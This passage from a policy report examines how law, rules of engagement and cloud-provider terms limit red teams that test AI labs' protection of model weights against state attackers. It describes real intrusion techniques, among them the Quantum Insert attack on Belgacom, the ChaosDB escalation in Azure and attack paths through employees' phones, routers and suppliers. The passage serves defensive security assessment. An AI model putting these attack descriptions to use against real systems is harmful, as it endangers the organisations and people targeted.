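The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which broadly makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorisation. Congress passed it in 1986 and last amended it in 2008, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Limits Application of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*.

In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the second part in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy for cases* (2022) explains that, under the ruling, someone who is allowed to see data does not break the Act by using it for an improper purpose. So a tester who is allowed to use the client's payroll database does not commit this crime by looking up a friend's salary, although she probably breaks her contract. The ruling doesn't protect her if she hacks into the outside company that processes the payroll.

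In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Department of Justice (2022) defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make that class of device or service safer. Legal News (2022) reported that looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, and that prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any charge under the Act. The department also said it would decline most cases based only on exceeding what a contract allowed, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022).

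The policy may not protect a red team that follows a stolen password from a lab into a supplier's network. The testers could say they were acting in good faith, but they were trying to find out whether someone could steal from the lab, which doesn't fit easily with a definition about making the supplier's kind of system safer. The supplier could also sue them. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy has no effect on civil claims under the Act and gives researchers no concrete assurance. State prosecutors don't have to follow the policy, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

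The policy may not have changed much in practice. The deputy attorney general said the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research (Marañon, 2022, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*).

### British law

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access to data is unauthorised if they neither control access to it nor have consent from someone who does. The Act contains five main offences.

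| Section | Offence | How a tester might commit it | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowingly seeking unauthorised access | Trying a stolen password on a supplier's server | 2 years |
| 2 | The same, in order to commit a further serious crime | Breaking in to commit fraud | 5 years |
| 3 | Impairing a computer without authority, deliberately or recklessly | Crashing the supplier's server with an unreliable exploit | 10 years |
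| 3ZA | Causing or risking serious damage, deliberately or recklessly | Knocking out a hospital that shares the server | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining tools for most of these offences | Selling an exploit while believing the buyer will probably misuse it | 2 years |

A tester who mistypes an address and accesses a stranger's server has probably committed none of these offences, because she did not know she lacked permission. This no longer applies if she notices the mistake and carries on.

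Most of these offences also apply to British nationals abroad, if what they do is illegal there too. Travelling therefore helps a British tester only if the local law is more lenient and the target computer is outside Britain. Industry bodies say in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* that some British firms already move sensitive research to countries with clearer laws.

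The British government has promised to change the Act. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. This would let researchers avoid conviction by showing that they met conditions written into the law. In May 2026 the government said it would include reform in a National Security Bill, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. In July the campaign, which lobbies for the change, still described that bill as forthcoming in *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. On 10 September 2026 the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* still contained no such defence.

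The government's proposed defence appears to be very narrow. People briefed on the plans told The Record that it would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, before they could check that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold. The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the conditions may change.

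Even a generous legal defence would do little for a red team. Portugal changed its law in 2025 to protect researchers who act in good faith without explicit permission. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), they may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately, may not install malware, and must delete any data within ten days of the fix. These terms suit a researcher who finds a flaw by chance, but they rule out installing a backdoor and keeping it secret for months, as a red team imitating a spy would want to do.

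Hansard's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022) records an amendment proposed by Lord Arbuthnot that came closer to what a red team needs. One of its grounds for a defence was that the owner would have consented to the test if they had known the circumstances. A lab's testers might have relied on this to break into a supplier, but they would have risked prison if they were wrong about whether the supplier would have consented.

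### One path to the weights

Suppose a state wants an AI lab's model weights and starts by hacking an engineer's personal phone. The hackers read her messages to learn which servers she works on and when she will be away. The lab can't authorise testers to break into the phone because it doesn't own it. The engineer could consent, but then she would know about the test, and the phone also holds messages from friends who have not consented. At most, the lab can authorise testing of the work accounts she uses on the phone.

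The hackers then take over her home router and wait for her work laptop to connect. The lab can consent to tests of the laptop but not of the router, because the router belongs to her or her internet provider and her family uses it too. Testers can still connect a lab laptop to a compromised router of their own, which tests the laptop properly and omits only the attack on her home router.

An attacker could also go through the company that makes the lab's laptop-management software. The lab can let testers attack its own installation, but it has no authority over the supplier's engineers or build machines, so its testers could not repeat the SolarWinds attack on that supplier.

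The lab's law firm is also useful to the hackers because it holds contracts and draft patents, and the lab's staff are used to opening its attachments. Law firms were among the victims of the Brickstorm campaign. The lab's testers could send its staff a forged email that appears to come from the firm, but they could not take over a lawyer's real mailbox without the firm's consent. A message from that mailbox would be more dangerous, since it would pass the technical checks that catch many forgeries and could continue a genuine conversation.

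Testers can attack the lab's own offices, laptops, staff accounts and internal code. But the lab's consent may not cover the servers that hold the weights, because the cloud provider that owns those servers sets its own testing terms.

The hackers need only one of these routes to work. If each of the four outside targets gave them an independent 10% chance of reaching the lab's network, they would have a 34% chance of getting in through at least one target the lab had no right to let anyone attack. An assumed breach can show what would happen after that, but it doesn't measure how likely the hackers were to get in.

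### What rules of engagement forbid

A contract usually forbids some things that the client could legally permit. Testers typically may not flood a system with traffic until it fails, or delete or encrypt live data. A careless exploit could stop a training run and cost the lab a lot of money. These bans make a test of theft only slightly less realistic, because a spy who wants to stay hidden also avoids crashing servers, but they matter much more in a test of sabotage.

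Clients also restrict what testers may copy. A tester who left with the real weights on her laptop would have leaked them, so teams copy marked dummy files instead. Copying a dummy file as large as the real weights would also test whether anyone notices a transfer that large.

Employees' private accounts, homes and families are normally off limits to testers. This rules out many of the best ways in, because people often protect their private accounts less well than their work ones. Some of DSIT's interviewees thought regulation had helped stop red teams from being overly aggressive and targeting individuals personally. Contracts also limit tests of whether staff can be bribed or coerced.

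Rules of engagement usually specify when testing may take place, whom to call if something breaks, and who can halt the test. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that formal rules make testers and clients accountable to each other. If the right person signed the rules, the client can check the team's actions against the agreed terms, and the team can show that it had permission.

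### The courthouse in Iowa

In 2019 Iowa's state court administrators hired Coalfire, a security firm, to test buildings including the Dallas County courthouse. Two of its testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the courthouse after midnight on 11 September and set off the alarm. They waited for the sheriff's deputies and showed them a letter of authorisation with the names of court officials to call. The deputies seemed satisfied, but the sheriff then arrived and arrested both men because the courthouse belonged to the county and, in his view, the state had no right to let anyone break into it.

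The two men spent the night in jail and faced burglary charges. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. Six years later the county agreed to pay the men $600,000 to settle a lawsuit over the arrest.

Nobody seriously suggested that the testers were thieves. The state courts had signed the contract and used the building, but the county owned the building. The contract was also a problem because court officials said they had not expected anyone to force their way in at night. The charges were under Iowa law, so a federal policy like the one the Justice Department adopted in 2022 would not have prevented them.

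An AI lab could easily make the same mistake. Its head of security may authorise a test of an office that a landlord owns and another company guards, or of a data centre shared with other tenants. The testers can reduce the risk by asking for proof of who controls each building and network, and by getting every owner to sign. They can't remove it entirely, because police called to a building at night have to decide whom to believe before anyone can check the lease.

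### What a state needs instead of consent

A state's hackers need permission from their own government, not from the target. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity by American agencies. Executive Order 12333, signed in 1981, is the main authority for the NSA's collection abroad. A 2018 law confirms that the military may conduct clandestine operations in cyberspace.

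In Britain, section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a secretary of state authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be illegal, and protects whoever carries them out from liability under British law. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 adds warrants for hacking, which it calls "equipment interference". A minister must consider the hacking necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must normally approve the warrant. These restraints may mean more paperwork for British state hackers than for a red team, but the state hackers don't need consent from the owner of the phone, router or law firm they target.

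The owner's wishes can also be irrelevant in domestic policing. Under section 10 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, telling police officers to keep out does not by itself make their access unauthorised, so a detective who enters a criminal forum does not commit a hacking offence merely because its rules ban police.

A government's permission protects its hackers only from prosecution by that government. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but a hacker who stays in China has little risk of being tried in an American court. A British tester who hacked the same companies from London without their consent would face prosecution at home and possibly extradition.

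Legal powers to hack foreign targets don't let a friendly intelligence agency give a lab a more realistic test. If an American lab asked the NSA to attack it, the agency would depend on the lab's consent, like any other tester, and could not use its foreign powers to hack an American engineer's phone.

### What a better contract could add

The lab could get permission to test some of the outside targets by asking in advance. It could include a right to test in its contract with the supplier, with only a few senior people at the supplier knowing the date. More than one of DSIT's interviewees had tested a client's suppliers in this way, after getting authorisation. The supplier might let the testers attack a copy of its build system that no other customer depends on. A small supplier that depends on the lab's business might agree, but a very large one has little reason to take the risk for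 one customer.

The law firm could agree to a narrower test. It might set up a mailbox for a fictional lawyer and a file for a fictional case, and let the testers use both against the lab without touching other clients' documents. To test phones and routers, the lab could pay a few employees who volunteer to use spare devices that the testers may attack. The volunteers would know that an attack might come, so they would probably be more careful than usual.

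More signatures would not solve every problem. A tester repeating the SolarWinds attack could not get consent from every customer that would receive the malicious update and still keep the test secret. Many of the people a state might use, such as an engineer's relatives or the owner of a hacked router in another country, have no relationship with the lab. The lab usually can't identify them in advance, and a state chooses its route only after seeing which ones are open.

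## Access that only a state has

Some means of access are state-only, meaning that they rest on sovereign power or on infrastructure a government has built up over decades. Examples are secretly ordering an email provider such as Google to hand over an engineer's messages and copying the traffic on an undersea cable. A testing firm could do neither, even if it had a billion dollars and every supplier had signed the lab's testing contract. A $7 million phone exploit is not state-only, because anyone with the money and a willing seller can buy one, and a lab can imitate it by giving its testers control of a phone.

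### What RAND's scores cover

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores each of its 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. A 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of carrying out the attack, a 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to more than 80% for a 5. RAND assumes that the victim has only basic security, plus any particular defence that the attack has to beat. The scores also account for whether the attackers would accept the cost and risk.

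RAND counts eight attacks as beyond the reach of OC1 to OC3, but its table has nine that score 1 for those classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. The difference may come from military takeover, the only one of the nine that also scores 1 for OC4. The last column below applies the definition of "state-only" given above and is not part of RAND's scoring.

| Attack | Chance for OC4 | Chance for OC5 | State-only? |
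|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors built into security products or standards | 20–40% | 20–40% | Mostly, though some large technology companies could do it |
| Working out a model's weights by querying it | 20–40% | 40–60% | No |
| Side channels, such as radio signals that equipment leaks | 20–40% | 40–60% | No |
| Getting past locks, guards and other entry controls | 40–60% | Over 80% | No |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% | No |
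| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% | No |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | 20–40% | Yes |
| Getting an agent hired | 40–60% | Over 80% | No |
| Pressure on the organisation itself | 40–60% | Over 80% | Often |

Most of these attacks require rare skills or a willingness to break the law, but not a government. For example, a lab could pay specialists to measure the radio signals its servers give off. Some attacks are unlikely to succeed even for the strongest states. RAND describes all of them as likely feasible for OC4 or OC5, yet it gives a backdoor at most a 40% chance of success in either class.

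The list also leaves out two avenues that depend heavily on state infrastructure. Eavesdropping and wiretaps, and "direct access to zero-days at scale", each score 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A criminal gang might tap one office's line, which is enough to keep wiretaps off the list, but it can't collect a country's internet traffic. The eight or nine attacks on the list are therefore a poor measure of how much access only a state has.

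The scores are rough. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts disagreed in general about OC4 and OC5, and they also differed widely on physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and unusual access to networks. They disagreed particularly about side channels and zero-days at scale.

RAND also mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. It warns that protecting them will be significantly harder for a lab in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

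### Reading traffic in bulk

Most data sent between continents travels through fibre-optic cables on the seabed. An agency with access to a cable, often through the company that operates it, can split the light so that one copy continues to its destination and another goes to the agency's computers. The computers discard most of the data but keep messages to or from selected addresses and records of who contacted whom. This is called bulk interception. Setting it up takes years of negotiation and engineering before anyone chooses a particular lab as a target.

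Encryption now hides the contents of most web traffic, but it doesn't normally hide the internet addresses at each end, the time, or the amount of data. The name of the website is often visible too. Ordinary phone calls and text messages are less protected because the phone company can access their contents, and a single call might be enough to reveal a training technique.

Suppose a lab sends a two-terabyte model between two data centres over a 10-gigabit line, which takes about 27 minutes. A state eavesdropping on the line can't read the weights, but it can infer from a burst of that size which buildings probably hold copies and when a new model is probably ready. If a training run fails at three in the morning, the home connections that suddenly become active may show which engineers look after it, and therefore whose laptops to attack.

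An agency can also store encrypted traffic and try to read it later. Modern web encryption uses a fresh key for each connection, so stealing a server's long-term key doesn't let the agency decrypt traffic it recorded earlier. A future quantum computer might break some of today's encryption methods, but a model decrypted ten years after it was recorded would probably be worth little.

States have sometimes known more about encryption than the public. Academics discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in the late 1980s, but RAND reports that the NSA knew about it by 1974. In 2015, researchers found that many secure connections relied on the same few prime numbers. They suspected that a state could do one enormous calculation and then read a significant share of those connections.

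A lab can simulate some of this access cheaply by recording a week of its own traffic as it leaves the building and asking its testers what the recording reveals about its staff and servers. The testers won't have a state's secret methods for breaking encryption, so the exercise shows only what a competent eavesdropper could learn from traffic it can't decrypt.

### Backdoors in the encryption itself

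For decades, many governments bought cipher machines from a Swiss company, Crypto AG. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned it and weakened its products so that they could read the messages. A penetration test at one of the company's customers would probably have found nothing wrong, because the weakness was part of the machines' design. A test would also struggle to find an implant that an agency had fitted to a server after intercepting the shipment.

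A design review can limit the damage from a backdoor without finding it. Thiergart and colleagues propose that links between a lab's most sensitive sites pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a state with a backdoor in one would still have to break the other. If the state had an independent 30% chance of a backdoor in each device, it would have backdoors in both 9% of the time. Real products can share components or standards, so the true figure would be higher.

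Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether any long-distance link can be made safe from the strongest states. For large transfers, their fallback is to carry the data on encrypted drives. This would be a serious burden for a lab that trains one model across several sites, and a red team could not tell the lab whether the burden was worthwhile. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some protections at the highest levels may be impossible without government help. A government might at least know which products its own agencies can break.

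### Belgacom

An agency that can see traffic can sometimes alter it. The best-documented case is an attack on Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked and *Der Spiegel* published in 2013 describe it as a GCHQ operation that used Quantum Insert, a technique developed by the NSA.

GCHQ first identified Belgacom engineers with useful access. When one of them opened a page on a site such as LinkedIn, equipment along the route detected the request, and a nearby server sent a forged reply. If the forgery arrived before the real page, the engineer's browser accepted it and loaded malicious code. According to a 2012 GCHQ document, more than half of attempts through LinkedIn succeeded. The engineers didn't have to click a suspicious link, so phishing training would not have helped.

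The hackers were trying to reach the routers of a Belgacom subsidiary that connects mobile networks in different countries, which would have helped them spy on travellers' phones. GCHQ has never confirmed the operation, and the details come mainly from its internal slides, which may exaggerate how well it went.

The same attack would be harder today. Nearly all major sites now encrypt their pages, and the browser checks a certificate before it accepts a reply. A state would need to forge that certificate, find a request that isn't encrypted, or attack a program that doesn't check certificates properly. RAND describes an operation, discovered in 2012, that forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting a weakness in an old algorithm.

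Testers can imitate Quantum Insert quite well. The lab can let them place a machine on the lab's internet connection, where they watch for requests and try to answer them before the real server does. It can also give them a certificate that its laptops trust, to stand in for a forged one. This would show whether the laptops and the defenders cope with a hostile network, but not how many places on the internet a state could attack from.

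### Orders to American companies

A state can also order a company to hand over data. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the country. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) explains that the government can compel phone and internet companies to provide access to the "backbone" of the internet, and email providers to hand over the messages of a specific address. *FISA* adds that an official oversight report mentioned another, secret technique that the government first received permission to use in 2022.

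Agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans, or anyone inside the United States. An American lab's staff would normally appear in the collection only if they wrote to a foreign target. A French lab that keeps its email with an American provider is more exposed. The United States has long said that it doesn't steal trade secrets to help its own companies, but it could regard a powerful foreign AI model as a matter of national security.

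People disagree about how far the power reaches. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government could force a huge range of companies to help it spy. The Justice Department promised to use the change narrowly. Labs most need to know whether the definition covers whoever runs their data centres, but the court decisions that might answer this are largely secret.

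The law then lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to renew it. Collection could continue under a court's annual approval, and companies still had a legal duty to comply, according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Senator Chuck Grassley, however, expected lawsuits and thought collection might stop for a time, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. Collection apparently continued, since the director of national intelligence later testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a renewal so that companies would not start refusing to comply. The court's existing approval runs until March 2027.

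A lab can simulate the result of such an order by giving its testers a copy of an engineer's mailbox to search for passwords, server names and plans, much as the SVR did with Microsoft's email. Testing whether the defenders notice would be pointless, because a provider that obeys a secret order can copy messages from its own servers without the customer seeing a strange login. The useful defence is to hold the encryption keys somewhere the provider can't reach, and a design review can check whether the lab has done this.

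### British and Chinese orders

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows the government to issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means of complying with future warrants. Those means can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The recipient must not reveal that the notice exists.

One notice became public anyway in February 2025, when the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users abroad. Apple could not comply without weakening an optional setting under which only the user held the keys, so it withdrew the setting from Britain and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August, after American pressure, the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October, newspapers were reporting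 a new notice that covered only British users.

As written, the power extended to a foreign company's customers around the world. A large company with its own government's support resisted the broadest version, but a small supplier might not have been able to. British users still lost the optional setting, and without it Apple holds keys to most of what they back up and can hand over that data in response to a warrant. A lab with a London office could ask what its engineers' phones save to iCloud, and it would not need a red team to do so.

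China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, argued in 2018 that Chinese law does not let the state force a company to plant backdoors in its equipment. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that a company could not realistically refuse the Communist Party, whatever the law said. Clarke's argument seems stronger, since Huawei could hardly expect an independent court to back it against the security services. But his argument also implies that the 2017 law may have changed little, and it doesn't show how often the state makes such demands.

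A lab's testers can find out what would happen if a supplier's engineer in Shanghai obeyed a government order, though not whether he would obey it. To test this, the lab gives the testers the supplier's remote-support login, tells nobody else, and sees how far they get. Before that, a design review should identify which suppliers hold keys or administrator accounts, and which governments can give orders to the people who use them.

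### Vulnerabilities reported within 48 hours

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. If a maker needs 60 days to write a patch, the ministry would know about the vulnerability up to 58 days before the patch is ready. No testing firm can buy this kind of early access, which a state can get at almost no cost by issuing a rule.

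RAND describes the rule as requiring disclosure to the state before anyone tells the company responsible for the product. The rule's text requires product makers to report within 48 hours but only encourages independent researchers to report. Researchers may still feel obliged to do so. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division, whose staff had reported a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j to its developers without promptly telling the ministry.

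It is also unclear how many of the reports reach hackers. RAND cites claims that the Chinese government has used them for attacks, and researchers at the Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that the ministry shared its database with part of the Ministry of State Security. Many reported flaws will be useless for an attack, and a foreign company with no business in China may never report to the ministry.

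The number of zero-days an attacker has matters for testing, and RAND argues that an attacker with 50 is a different kind of threat from one with two. If a lab has four layers of defence, an attacker with two suitable exploits gets through two of them and has to beat the others by ordinary means. An attacker with 50 may have one for every layer, including the monitoring software. A lab can imitate the attacker with two exploits by granting its testers two footholds. To imitate the attacker with 50, it would have to grant them access to almost everything, and the test would show only that someone with that much access can steal the weights. The lab would learn more by reviewing the design on paper to find any single product whose failure would expose the weights.

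### Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-approved wiretaps. The Act also forbids interception without lawful authority, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) points out, but the ban does not stop a foreign government from using the wiretapping equipment.

In 2024 it emerged that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American phone companies. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, a congressional committee told Verizon, AT&T and Lumen in letters that the hackers had potentially accessed court-authorised wiretap requests and internet traffic, and a congressional research report said they "may have" entered the wiretap system itself. That November, American officials confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records,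 intercepted the communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information that police had requested under court orders. This doesn't establish that the hackers could start their own wiretaps.

The hackers gained some of the access that a home government has, without its legal powers and without needing exotic tools. In August 2025 CISA (2025) and its partners, drawing on investigations in several countries, warned that Chinese state hackers were keeping long-term access to networks around the world. According to the full advisory, the hackers were succeeding with publicly known flaws, and investigators had not seen them use any zero-days. The activity overlapped only partially with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, according to the NSA (2025), so the advisory may not describe how every one of the phone companies was breached.

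Intruders had done something similar in Greece twenty years earlier, when they took over the interception functions in Vodafone's exchanges and listened in on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. RAND adds that Chinese groups obtained and used NSA exploits years before the public learned of them.

A lab can't let its testers attack a phone company, but with its executives' consent, it can give the testers a month of those executives' call records and text messages and see what they can work out. If the texts include login codes, the lab should stop sending codes by text.

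The lab may have a weakness similar to the phone companies' wiretap systems. RAND's interviewees said that even in well-protected systems, a few people in the legal department or elsewhere may have emergency or compliance access to every encryption key. Their accounts can bypass most of the other defences, and some of them know little about security. Unlike the wiretap systems, these accounts belong to the lab, so a red team needs only the lab's permission to attack them.

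## Cloud infrastructure that testers may not attack

A lab can let testers attack its own emergency accounts. But if it rents its computers, the systems those accounts run on belong to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The provider decides who may attack those systems, and it usually doesn't let its customers' testers do so.

### Where the weights sit

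When nobody is using a model, its weights are encrypted files in the provider's storage. A separate key management service controls the keys that decrypt them. To run the model, a server proves its identity to that service, decrypts the files, and loads the weights into the memory of the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. On an ordinary cloud server, the weights stay unencrypted in that memory while the model runs.

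The lab may be renting only part of the server. A program called a hypervisor can split one physical computer into several virtual machines and isolate the customers using them from one another. The provider manages all its machines through a control plane, the set of systems that creates servers, attaches storage and changes permissions. When an engineer at the lab asks for 1,000 more servers, the request goes to the control plane.

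Cloud providers split security work with their customers under what they call a shared responsibility model. Broadly, the provider secures the equipment and the software it runs, and the customer secures whatever it puts there, including its settings.

| Layer | Who secures it | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's software and accounts | The lab | Anything the stolen account can read |
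| Storage | The provider runs it; the lab decides who can read its files | The weights, but probably encrypted |
| Key management | The provider runs it; the lab decides which accounts can use the keys | The means to decrypt the weights |
| Hypervisor | The provider | The memory of every virtual machine on the server |
| Control plane | The provider | Access to many customers' machines |
| Accelerators | The provider maintains them; the lab runs its code on them | The weights while the model is running |
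| Building | The provider or its landlord | Disks, cables and chips |

The division of responsibility depends on the service. OpenAI rents bare-metal servers (whole machines without a provider's hypervisor) from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Their *Master Services Agreement* makes OpenAI "solely responsible" for securing its environment and data, unless CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching agreed security standards. If a state stole OpenAI's weights using a zero-day in CoreWeave's equipment, and CoreWeave had met those standards, OpenAI would apparently be responsible for the loss, even though it did not run the layer with the flaw.

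### What the providers allow

A lab can run a penetration test of its own AWS account without AWS's approval, but it may not test AWS's infrastructure or services. To run a red-team exercise, it must send AWS a request form that fully describes the plan. The lab can keep the exercise secret from its own defenders but not from AWS, so it can't fairly test whether AWS would have noticed the attack without being told.

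In 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring approval for tests of a customer's own Azure resources. It also encourages testers to try to break out of certain shared containers, the walled-off spaces where different customers' programs run. Testers who succeed must stop and report it. They may not explore the internal network, collect passwords or move to another machine, which is what a state's hackers would do next. They also may not use a Microsoft engineer's password, even one that has already leaked publicly.

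According to its *Cloud Security FAQ*, Google doesn't require notice either, as long as a test affects only the customer's own projects. Google's acceptable use policy forbids testing its services for vulnerabilities unless the customer's contract expressly allows it.

Oracle has the most detailed conditions of the five. A customer must give notice before testing even its own resources. Unless it negotiates other terms, it may test each service once a year for at most ten days in a row, and any outside testing firm must be on Oracle's list. European regulators require twelve weeks for a bank's red team, about eight times as long.

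| Provider | No permission needed | Notice or permission needed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Penetration tests of the customer's own account | Red-team exercises, simulated phishing, malware tests | Tests of AWS's infrastructure and services |
| Microsoft Azure | Tests of the customer's own resources; break-outs from some shared containers | Hired testers need the customer's written authorisation | Going further after a break-out; other customers' data; phishing Microsoft's staff |
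| Google Cloud | Tests of the customer's own projects | Tests of Google's services, if the contract allows them | Tests that affect other customers |
| Oracle Cloud | None | Own resources: five business days' notice; services such as storage: approval | The control plane; breaking the separation between customers; tricking Oracle's staff |
| CoreWeave's standard policy | Tests of the customer's own environment | Disruptive tests: a request 14 days ahead and written permission | Disruptive tests without that permission |

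### Why they refuse

The main reason is the risk to other customers. Microsoft explained in an earlier version of its *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* that its cloud often hosts several customers on shared infrastructure. Suppose a lab's testers try an exploit against a hypervisor that also runs a hospital's booking system. The lab can't consent on the hospital's behalf to the risk that a failed exploit crashes the server and takes the booking system down, or that a successful one lets the testers read patients' records.

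Providers also have trouble telling tests from attacks. An old AWS blog post said that penetration tests normally broke the company's rules because they were "often indistinguishable from real attacks". If providers routinely let customers attack the control plane, they might mistake a real intruder for a tester.

These are good reasons, but providers also have a commercial interest in controlling what customers find out. Oracle treats all findings as confidential and lets customers use them only to decide whether the service meets their security needs. CoreWeave asks customers to keep vulnerability reports private unless both sides agree to publish. Secrecy protects customers while the provider fixes a flaw, but it makes it harder for labs to compare providers.

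### Who tests these layers instead

The providers do much of this testing themselves. Microsoft says it uses red teams against the cloud infrastructure it manages, and Oracle says it regularly runs penetration tests on its own infrastructure. Such teams can have advantages that no customer's testers have, such as access to the source code and permission to attack the real control plane. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, and outsiders rarely see what they tried or how often they succeeded.

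Bug bounties add outside testers. In December 2025 Microsoft widened its programme to cover flaws in its online services that had no bounty before (Gallagher, 2025). It has since received more than 300 additional reports and paid more than $800,000 for flaws that would not have qualified earlier, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Outsiders can find serious weaknesses even under strict rules. In Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2026*, a research competition, they found ways to cross from one customer's systems towards another's without opening anyone else's data.

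Governments also require some testing. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for use by US agencies. Accredited assessors test each service, and the provider usually chooses and pays them. In its 2022 guidance, FedRAMP told assessors to try to get from one customer's account into another's, and from a customer's account into the provider's management systems. A lab's own testers are usually not allowed to try either.

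### ChaosDB

In August 2021, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz showed how much these tests can miss. They were studying Cosmos DB, an Azure database service that included notebooks, pages where customers could write and run code next to their data.

The researchers opened a notebook in their own account and found that some of their code ran with full administrator rights inside its container. They used those rights to remove firewall rules that separated the container from Azure's internal network. An internal service then gave them certificates that granted access to the systems managing the databases. From those systems they could get the main keys to thousands of other customers' databases, which would have let them read, change or delete the contents.

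Microsoft had switched the notebook feature on for new and existing customers earlier that year, so some were exposed without having chosen to use it. A customer's penetration test would not have revealed the problem, because a customer could be exposed even with correct settings. Microsoft disabled the feature within 48 hours of Wiz's report and said it had no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. It paid Wiz $40,000. Most exploits sold to governments around 2016 fetched more than that, so a less scrupulous researcher might have earned more by selling the flaw.

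Azure already had FedRAMP approval at the time. The notebook feature may have been outside the assessors' scope, but customers could not have learned of the flaw from the approval. Microsoft's own testers had either missed the flaw or not looked for it.

Under Microsoft's current rules, the researchers would have had to stop early in this chain, after escaping the container's restrictions. They could have reported the escape but not gone on to collect the certificates. Microsoft could still have worked out the rest because it knows its own network, but an outsider who has to stop at the first flaw can't show how much damage a state could do with it.

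ChaosDB is poor evidence of how easily someone could steal weights from Azure, because it was a flaw in a database service and a lab would normally keep its weights in file storage. It does show that an attacker can get from one customer's account into another's. Like ChaosDB, the theft of Microsoft's signing key in the Storm-0558 case was a failure inside the provider, and customers had no way to test for it.

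### What the lab sees of the results

Labs usually get only a summary of a cloud provider's penetration tests. Oracle offers customers such summaries for some services under a non-disclosure agreement. It also has an outside firm test its cloud applications at least once a year, partly to satisfy customers' auditors. From a summary, a lab can learn that a test took place and roughly what it covered, but the summary may leave out what the testers needed to know to succeed.

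CoreWeave promised to give OpenAI information about its security standards on request and to follow recognised industry standards such as SOC 2, which involves an outside audit but not necessarily an attempt to break in.

This limits what an outside assessor can conclude about the lab. Suppose the assessor's red team spends three months attacking the lab's accounts and software and never reaches the weights. The assessor still has only the provider's documents for the hypervisor and control plane. The assessor should report which layers the testers attacked and which were judged only from documents. Otherwise a reader may assume the red team tested everything between the internet and the weights.

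The assessor can still ask the provider how many employees can reach the lab's machines. Other useful questions are when a red team last tried to get from one customer's account to another's, where it started, and whether the defenders noticed. A provider that won't answer may still be secure, but the assessor has no basis for giving it credit.

### Negotiating a joint test

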